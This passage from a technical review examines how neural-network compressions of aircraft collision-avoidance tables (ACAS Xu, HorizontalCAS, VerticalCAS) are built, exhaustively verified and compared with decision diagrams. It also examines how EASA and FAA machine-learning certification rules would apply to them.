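| Hidden layers | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 3 to 5 |
| Units per layer | 25, 50, 100, 150, 200 | 50 to 100 |
| Training target | All scores, or only the best advisory | Only the best advisory |

LeakyReLU lets a small fraction of each negative input through, and GELU replaces ReLU's sharp corner with a smooth curve. The options give 120 combinations, and training each one five times for all 49 parts of the two tables produces 29,400 networks.

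Both alternatives often outperform ReLU on other tasks. Christensen and colleagues suggest that ReLU did better here because the advisories change abruptly from one region to the next. Layers wider than 100 units brought little improvement on average, and their results varied more between training runs.

Networks trained only to pick the best advisory left at least ten times fewer errors than those trained on all the scores, particularly when the networks were small. Damour and colleagues had found the opposite, but they tested this kind of training on only one design, which had wide layers that narrowed toward the output. Without the scores, however, these Safety Nets are exact only for encounters with one intruder.

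The final HorizontalCAS networks have three hidden layers of 100 units, and the VerticalCAS networks have five. Training took 77 hours for HorizontalCAS and 269 hours for VerticalCAS.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Errors stored (calculated) | About 7,500 | About 814,000 |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored errors | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
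| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per advisory, on a desktop processor | 20 µs | 46 µs |

The study's discussion of the sweep does not match these results. According to the discussion, the share of errors is typically ten to a hundred times lower for VerticalCAS than for HorizontalCAS, because VerticalCAS has more training points and no angles. In the final networks, the VerticalCAS share is about six times higher.

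### Testing the saving

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with a 4 GiB table for ACAS X and report savings of almost three orders of magnitude for HorizontalCAS and slightly more than one for VerticalCAS. But the Safety Nets reproduce only the best advisory at each point in the much smaller tables of the two simplified models. A fair baseline is a plain list of those advisories at one byte per grid point.

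| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Full score table, 4 bytes per score | 43 MB | 1,313 MB |
| Safety Net | 5.0 MB | 233.7 MB |
| Plain list of advisories | 2.2 MB | 36.5 MB |

The plain list is less than half the size of the Safety Net for HorizontalCAS and less than a sixth of the size for VerticalCAS. It is just as accurate and needs no training. The Safety Nets take less space than the full score tables, but all of that saving comes from discarding the scores, and the networks and their stored errors add some of it back.

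A plain list is compact because the position of each byte identifies its state. Errors are scattered across the grid, so a Safety Net has to store the coordinates of each one. If a fraction e of the points are wrong and each stored error takes b bytes, the errors take up

e · b bytes per grid point,

and the networks come on top of that. In VerticalCAS, e is 0.0223 and b is about 285, which gives 6.4 bytes per point, compared with one byte for the plain list. In HorizontalCAS, the errors take up only about 0.75 bytes per point, but the networks alone are larger than the list.

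Much of this space is avoidable. The software keeps the errors in a search tree designed for convenience, but Christensen and colleagues calculate that a VerticalCAS error needs only 17 bytes, with four bytes for each of its four coordinates and one for the advisory. They estimate that this would reduce the VerticalCAS total to 20 MiB, though at 17 bytes each, the errors counted above would take up about 15 MiB. The plain list could also shrink to about 17 MiB by storing two advisories in each byte, since four bits are enough to encode any of the nine advisories.

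Safety Nets might still work on full-size tables. Christensen and colleagues estimate that ACAS Xa has 130 million states per previous advisory. With nine previous advisories, a plain list would take up 1.2 GB, more than twice the 512 MB in a current flight management computer. A Safety Net with 17-byte entries and the same error rate would need about 440 MB plus the networks, which might just fit. For ACAS Xu, their estimates imply about 48 billion states. Even with an error rate of 0.35%, the errors would take up about 3.5 GB.

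These projections assume a constant error rate. A finer grid might make the table easier to learn, because neighboring points would more often share an advisory, while extra variables such as speed might make it harder. The small tables don't show which effect would be larger, and Christensen and colleagues describe the sizes they report as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate for certified ACAS X.

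### Agreement between grid points

Damour and colleagues' test covers every point inside a box, while the exhaustive sweep covers only the grid points. A network could be right at all eight corners of a box and still give a wrong advisory in the middle.

Christensen and colleagues deal with this by rounding each state to the nearest grid point before the system checks its stored errors or runs the network. The network therefore never receives an input that they did not test, and the system gives the same advice as a table that rounds. If an engineer removed the rounding, for example to make the advice change more smoothly, the guarantee would no longer cover states between grid points.

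Rounding introduces its own position errors at long range, where the grid is coarse. In HorizontalCAS, it can shift the position of an intruder 11,000 ft away by about 860 ft sideways. Rounding also removes the smoother alerting boundary that may have helped earlier networks outperform their table.

The sources disagree on whether this departs from the real system. Christensen and colleagues write that the original implementations interpolate between grid points, while Boniol and colleagues describe ACAS Xu as using the nearest grid point.

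The two kinds of Safety Net also define a correct advisory differently. When the corners of a box have different advisories, Damour and colleagues accept any of them, not just the nearest corner's. Their system can therefore pass the test without matching the rounded table exactly. Neither method corrects the table, so if the table's advice leads to an NMAC, a perfect Safety Net gives the same advice.

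### Rounding the inputs to make every case testable

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, use the same rounding without a table of stored errors. If f is the network and q rounds each input to a grid value, the aircraft uses

f(q(x)).

Rounding the inputs makes a solver unnecessary, as in Bak and Tran's backward search, because a program can verify any property by running the network on every rounded input. The test can run on the same hardware and software as the final system, so arithmetic rounding errors cannot invalidate the result.

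The ACAS Xu table is not public, so Jia and Rinard extended HorizontalCAS with four possible speeds for each aircraft and trained new networks. For one value of τ and one previous advisory, this gives

32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 states.

They compared their method with ReluVal on property 9, which requires "strong left" when an intruder is close and slightly to the right.

| | Small network (5 layers of 50 units) | Large network (7 layers of 100 units) |
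|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| ReluVal, property 9 | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Rounded inputs, property 9 | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Rounded inputs, all 860,672 states | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

The last row is the most useful result because one pass over all the states is enough to check any number of properties. The comparison with ReluVal is less direct because ReluVal proves the property for the original network at every input in the region, while the faster method proves it for a network that rounds its inputs.

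The check of property 9 also seems to have missed some cases. Jia and Rinard tested the 60 grid points inside the property's region: five distances, two bearings, one heading, two ownship speeds and three intruder speeds. But a property about real encounters has to include every grid point that an encounter in the region can round to. The region extends to a bearing of −0.4 radians, which rounds to −0.471, a grid value outside the region. Including this bearing raises the number of points to 90, and the extra 30 would take almost no time to test.

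Enumeration remains practical for much larger tables. The large network processed about a million states per second on one processor core. At that rate, processing the roughly 450 million states in Boniol and colleagues' ACAS Xu tables would take about seven and a half minutes, and processing 48 billion states would take about 13 hours.

### Making the table itself small

Boniol and colleagues store only the best advisories in binary decision diagrams, which shrinks five ACAS Xu tables from 944 MB each to about 12 MB in total.

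To build a diagram, they number each variable's grid values in binary, which describes each state with 30 bits. The diagram tests one bit at a time. If a table advised a turn at the four shortest of eight distances, for instance, the first bit of the distance number would determine the advice, and the diagram could skip the other two.

The saving depends on how the numbers are encoded and on the order of the tests. In ordinary binary, going from a distance of 3 (011) to 4 (100) changes all three bits. Boniol and colleagues use Gray code, in which neighboring values always differ by one bit (3 is 010 and 4 is 110), so nearby states are more likely to share parts of the diagram. For the table whose previous advisory is "strong right", a better test order reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

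They then converted the diagrams to about 1.5 million lines of C code and checked it against every table entry. They measured the code's speed for the previous advisory "strong right".

| Platform | Network, average | Diagram, average | Diagram, slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 1.6 µs | 0.45 µs | 2,640 µs |
| BeagleBone Green | 514 µs | 7.4 µs | 5,786 µs |
| BeagleBone X15 | 72 µs | 2.9 µs | 1,064 µs |
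| RISC-V board | 279 µs | 5.4 µs | 404 µs |
| Kria KR260 | 199 µs | 3.1 µs | 188 µs |
| ZCU102 (FPGA) | – | 1.4 µs | 2.2 µs |

The FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, gave the most predictable times, although the diagram used more than 70% of its on-chip memory. The network times may be too low. The fastest network run on the BeagleBone Green took 1.1 µs, too short for a small processor to do about 13,000 multiplications, so some runs probably didn't evaluate the whole network.

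### Checking the properties on the table

A decision diagram also makes the table easy to verify. A program combines the diagram with the property to find every state in the property's region that receives a forbidden advisory. If there are none, the property holds at every grid point. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties this way for each previous advisory.

| Property | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
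|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Violated | Holds | Holds | Violated | Violated |
| 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10 | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 5 | Holds | Holds | Violated | Holds | Violated |
| 7 | Holds | Violated | Violated | Holds | Holds |
| 8 | – | Holds | – | – | – |

They conclude that several properties proved for the networks fail on the tables, and question whether the table or the properties should define correct behavior. The results do not fully support this conclusion. *Reluplex* defined properties 5 and 7 only for networks whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and both hold on the table for that advisory. The violations occur on tables for other previous advisories, where nobody had claimed these properties should hold.

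The verdicts on properties 1 and 2 are also hard to interpret. Both properties concern the score for "clear of conflict", but the diagrams contain no scores, so Boniol and colleagues must have tested a different condition, perhaps that "clear of conflict" is the best advisory. That would explain why the two properties have the same verdict in every column. Because the tested condition differed, these results do not show whether the table violates the original property 2.

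The results for properties 7 and 8 are the most informative. The networks violate both, but the tables satisfy them for the previous advisories that *Reluplex* specified. This suggests that the violations are errors in the networks, not advice copied from the table. The evidence is not conclusive, because these tables may differ from the one used for training, and a network can also fail between grid points.

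Boniol and colleagues also checked a new property that relates two inputs. It requires "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly behind the ownship, on nearly the same heading and no faster. Such an intruder can hardly catch up, so the property is another test for needless alerts. It holds on all five tables.

### What the exact methods leave out

The diagrams need about 0.03 bytes per state, while the Safety Nets need 2.3 for HorizontalCAS and 6.4 for VerticalCAS. The comparison is not exact, because the tables are different and a finer grid usually contains more repetition. Still, the gap is large enough that the diagrams are the more promising way to store exact advice for a single intruder. Building decision diagrams for the open HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS tables would allow a direct comparison.

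The diagrams would also need to include the scores to handle several intruders. Boniol and colleagues estimate that this would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. They suggest saving space by handling large regions of constant advice separately, but they have not yet built a version with scores.

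## What aviation certification would ask for

A manufacturer needs a regulator's approval before a neural network or compressed table can be used on an aircraft. The regulator will examine both how engineers developed the software and how well it performs. The existing software rules fit neural networks badly. Regulators and standards bodies are drafting new ones, but the drafts do not yet cover the most critical systems.

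### Why conventional software assurance fits badly

Manufacturers usually develop airborne software under DO-178C, an RTCA standard. Engineers refine the system's requirements until each is detailed enough for a programmer to implement. They record which code implements which requirement, so that an auditor can trace either one to the other. They also write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests execute. Code that no test reaches may indicate a missing requirement or an unintended function. The amount of evidence required depends on the software's assurance level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety.

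A trained network breaks this chain. An ACAS Xu network has one main requirement, to reproduce its part of the score table, but nothing links any one of its 13,305 parameters to a particular requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE on a planned standard for machine learning, identifies this loss of traceability as a gap in current certification. A lookup table also contains millions of numbers that no programmer chose, but each is the score of one advisory in one state and can be tested against the official value.

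Code coverage is also a poor measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested. The program that runs a network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero. A single input to the network normally gives some of the 300 ReLUs positive inputs and others negative ones, so testing one encounter can execute every line and take every branch.

The FAA also concludes on its machine learning web page, *Technical Discipline*, that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

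### The W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, sets out an alternative in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA's process has two such dips and looks like a W, an idea that came from EASA's 2020 study with the avionics company Daedalean. For a network that replaces a score table, the main steps would be:

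1. Engineers write the requirements and define the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network has to work.
2. They prepare the data, in this case the score table, and check that it is accurate and complete.
3. They train the network and verify it on the development computer, which completes the first V.
4. They convert the network into software for the aircraft's computer and check that its behavior has not changed.
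5. They verify the converted network on that computer, and then together with the sensors and other equipment.
6. They confirm that the data and tests covered the whole domain.

Each step has numbered objectives, with codes such as LM for learning and IMP for implementation. The pyCASX developers' warning about converted networks shows that the fourth step is a practical concern for these networks.

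EASA will not at first accept learned components at level A or B, or networks that continue to learn in service. The second restriction does not affect the ACAS Xu networks, whose weights stay the same after training. EASA also does not allow a manufacturer to lower the assurance level of items within a learned component, so the stored corrections in a Safety Net would not let its network meet a lower level.

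### Where the rules stand in December 2026

EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, although it may apply them to individual certification projects. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists its later work, including a proposal for detailed specifications that responds to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation, but EASA's September 2026 list does not include it.

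In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning, and it relies on industry standards. The main candidate is a joint standard that SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting. SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The two bodies then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft.

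| Document | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | Machine learning; initially excludes levels A and B |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
| EASA rule proposal NPA 2025-07 | Published 10 November 2025 | General specifications for trustworthy AI |
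| FAA roadmap | Published July 2024 | Principles for assuring AI |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft; target 31 December 2026 | Networks trained before use on known answers; level C at most |

The limit at level C may be the biggest obstacle. Christensen and colleagues write that an incorrect ACAS X advisory could have catastrophic consequences. If a safety assessment assigned the network to level A or B for that reason, the manufacturer could not use the first version of the joint standard, and EASA would not initially accept the application, however good the proofs were.

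The limits apply to learned components. Boniol and colleagues' decision diagrams contain no trained network, so Issue 02 would not cover them, and engineers could check the diagrams' code against the table by ordinary methods. This is another advantage of the diagrams for aircraft that face only one intruder at a time.

### Collision avoidance as a worked example

European certification researchers have used ACAS Xu to test the new approach. EASA's research project MLEAP studied how to show that a network generalizes, that its data are complete and that it is robust. According to Christensen and colleagues, its 2024 final report defines an operational design domain for ACAS Xu and HorizontalCAS using the ranges of the network's inputs. Other researchers also include weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time. The narrower definition makes exhaustive checking possible, because a program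 can list every combination of distance and angle on a grid, but it excludes the pilot's response, which has to be verified separately.

Gabreau and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the first Safety Net, published an assurance case for that hybrid ACAS Xu controller in 2022. An assurance case breaks a claim, such as "the controller is acceptably safe", into smaller claims until each rests on specific evidence. According to Christensen and colleagues, this one uses the lookup table as the formal specification, so agreement with the table counts as verification of the requirements, and the Safety Net corrects any disagreement. The case links its evidence to objectives in an early draft of the joint standard.

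ForMuLA, a 2023 study of formal methods by EASA and Collins Aerospace, used as its example a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings, not a collision avoidance system.

### Matching evidence to objectives

The table pairs the main kinds of evidence with the EASA objectives whose wording fits them best.

| Evidence | Objective it could support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
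| A proved property | LM-10: verify the trained network against its requirements | All other requirements |
| A proof that advice stays the same near a given input | LM-12 and LM-13: verify stability and robustness | The rest of the input space |
| A proof that two versions of a network agree | IMP-06: show that conversion preserved the network's properties | Whether either version is right |
| Agreement with the table at every grid point | LM-10, for the requirement to match the table | States between grid points; errors in the table |
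| A closed-loop proof | DA-07: check that the requirements are the right ones | Behavior outside the proof's assumptions |

A proved property counts toward LM-10 only if it is one of the system's requirements. The ten ACAS Xu properties would make a poor set of requirements because none of them requires the aircraft to avoid a collision. A closed-loop proof directly addresses collision avoidance, but it concerns the whole encounter, so it belongs partly to the safety assessment of the complete system.

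EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness but says current research appears to limit them to "local evaluations". That is too pessimistic for networks with few inputs, since solvers now settle even property 7, which covers an ACAS Xu network's entire input range. EASA also suggests using solvers to find inputs that mislead a network and adding those inputs to the training data, much as counterexample-guided repair does.

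### Does a Safety Net comply by construction?

Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net meets three important objectives by construction: LM-04, LM-10 and IMP-11. The argument is strongest for LM-10, fairly strong for LM-04 and weakest for IMP-11.

LM-04 requires a limit on how much worse a network may perform in service than in development. One formula in EASA's concept paper puts this gap below

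√((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of training points, δ is the accepted probability that the limit is wrong, and d measures how many different patterns this type of network can fit. Each of Christensen and colleagues' HorizontalCAS networks has 53,792 training points and 21,105 parameters. If d equals the number of parameters, a common rule of thumb, and δ is 1%, the formula gives 0.80. The error rate in service could then be up to 80 percentage points higher than in training, which is useless as a guarantee.

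EASA also allows limits based on separate test data. With n random tests, a standard limit is √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), or about 0.15 percentage points for a million tests. But both formulas assume the data are a random sample of the inputs the network will receive in service, which a regular grid is not.

A Safety Net avoids the problem by rounding every state to a grid point that a program has already checked. It never receives an unfamiliar input within its range, so the gap is zero. However, this does not guarantee that rounding is safe. If the correct turn changes between two grid points, the aircraft can turn too late even when the system matches the table perfectly.

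Proposed Issue 03 splits LM-04 into two objectives, one for a limit calculated in advance and one for a limit confirmed afterward. Christensen and colleagues say the split helps Safety Nets because exhaustive checking satisfies the second objective, but they acknowledge that the available formulas are still too loose to satisfy the first.

For LM-10, the exhaustive check fully verifies the requirement to match the table at every grid point. It does not verify other requirements, such as those for security, data recording or detecting inputs outside the permitted range. It also assumes that the table is correct, which engineers have to establish separately, for example by simulating encounters or applying closed-loop methods to the table itself.

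For safety-related applications, EASA also says that test data should share no points with the training data, but Christensen and colleagues use the whole table for both training and testing. A regulator might accept this because the check leaves no grid point untested, but the manufacturer would have to justify the exception.

IMP-11 requires testing the network on the aircraft's computer, and then in its subsystem with realistic connections to the sensors. Christensen and colleagues built and timed their Safety Nets on a workstation. Rounding can differ between machines, so on the aircraft's computer the network might make an error that is missing from the stored list.

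Repeating the check on the aircraft's computer would solve this problem. At the speed Christensen and colleagues report, running all 36.5 million VerticalCAS states on their workstation's processor would take about 28 minutes. A computer 300 times slower would need about six days. The tests with sensors would still be needed, and no program can list every possible sequence of sensor readings.

### What a proof about the network leaves out

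ACAS X handles sensor error by averaging scores over several estimates of the intruder's state. Suppose it has two estimates with the scores below, where the highest is best.

| Estimate | Weight | Clear of conflict | Weak left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Second | 0.4 | −5.0 | −1.5 |
| Weighted average | | −2.6 | −1.26 |

"Weak left" has the better average score, because "clear of conflict" would be much worse if the second estimate were right. A Safety Net that stores only the best advisory has no scores to average. It could take a weighted vote, but "clear of conflict" would win with 60% of the vote. Christensen and colleagues' Safety Nets therefore can't replace the table in this calculation, even with only one intruder.

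A proof about a network's formula also does not cover the compiled program or the computer that runs it. EASA expects engineers to develop that software under the existing rules and to account for memory use and the longest possible running time. It notes that current hardware guidance does not address features specific to graphics processors. That gap should not affect the Safety Nets, which ran faster on an ordinary processor than on a graphics processor.

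The pilot's response matters as much as the advisory. Christensen and colleagues assume that the pilot first judges whether a maneuver is safe, which takes time. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove VerticalCAS safe with delayed pilot responses until they added a rule against repeated reversals.

In EASA's classification, a system that advises a pilot would probably be Level 1, which covers assistance to people. If an uncrewed aircraft maneuvered by itself but a remote pilot could always override it, the system would be Level 2. Without such oversight it would be Level 3, which only Proposed Issue 03 addresses.

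Finally, the intruder may have its own collision avoidance system. Christensen and colleagues assume no coordination between the aircraft and say that this matches the assumptions behind ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu. Yet when they compare the simplified models with the standards, they list coordination among the state information that the models omit. To certify a network for encounters between two equipped aircraft, engineers would also need evidence that the two systems choose compatible maneuvers, including when a coordination message arrives late or not at all.
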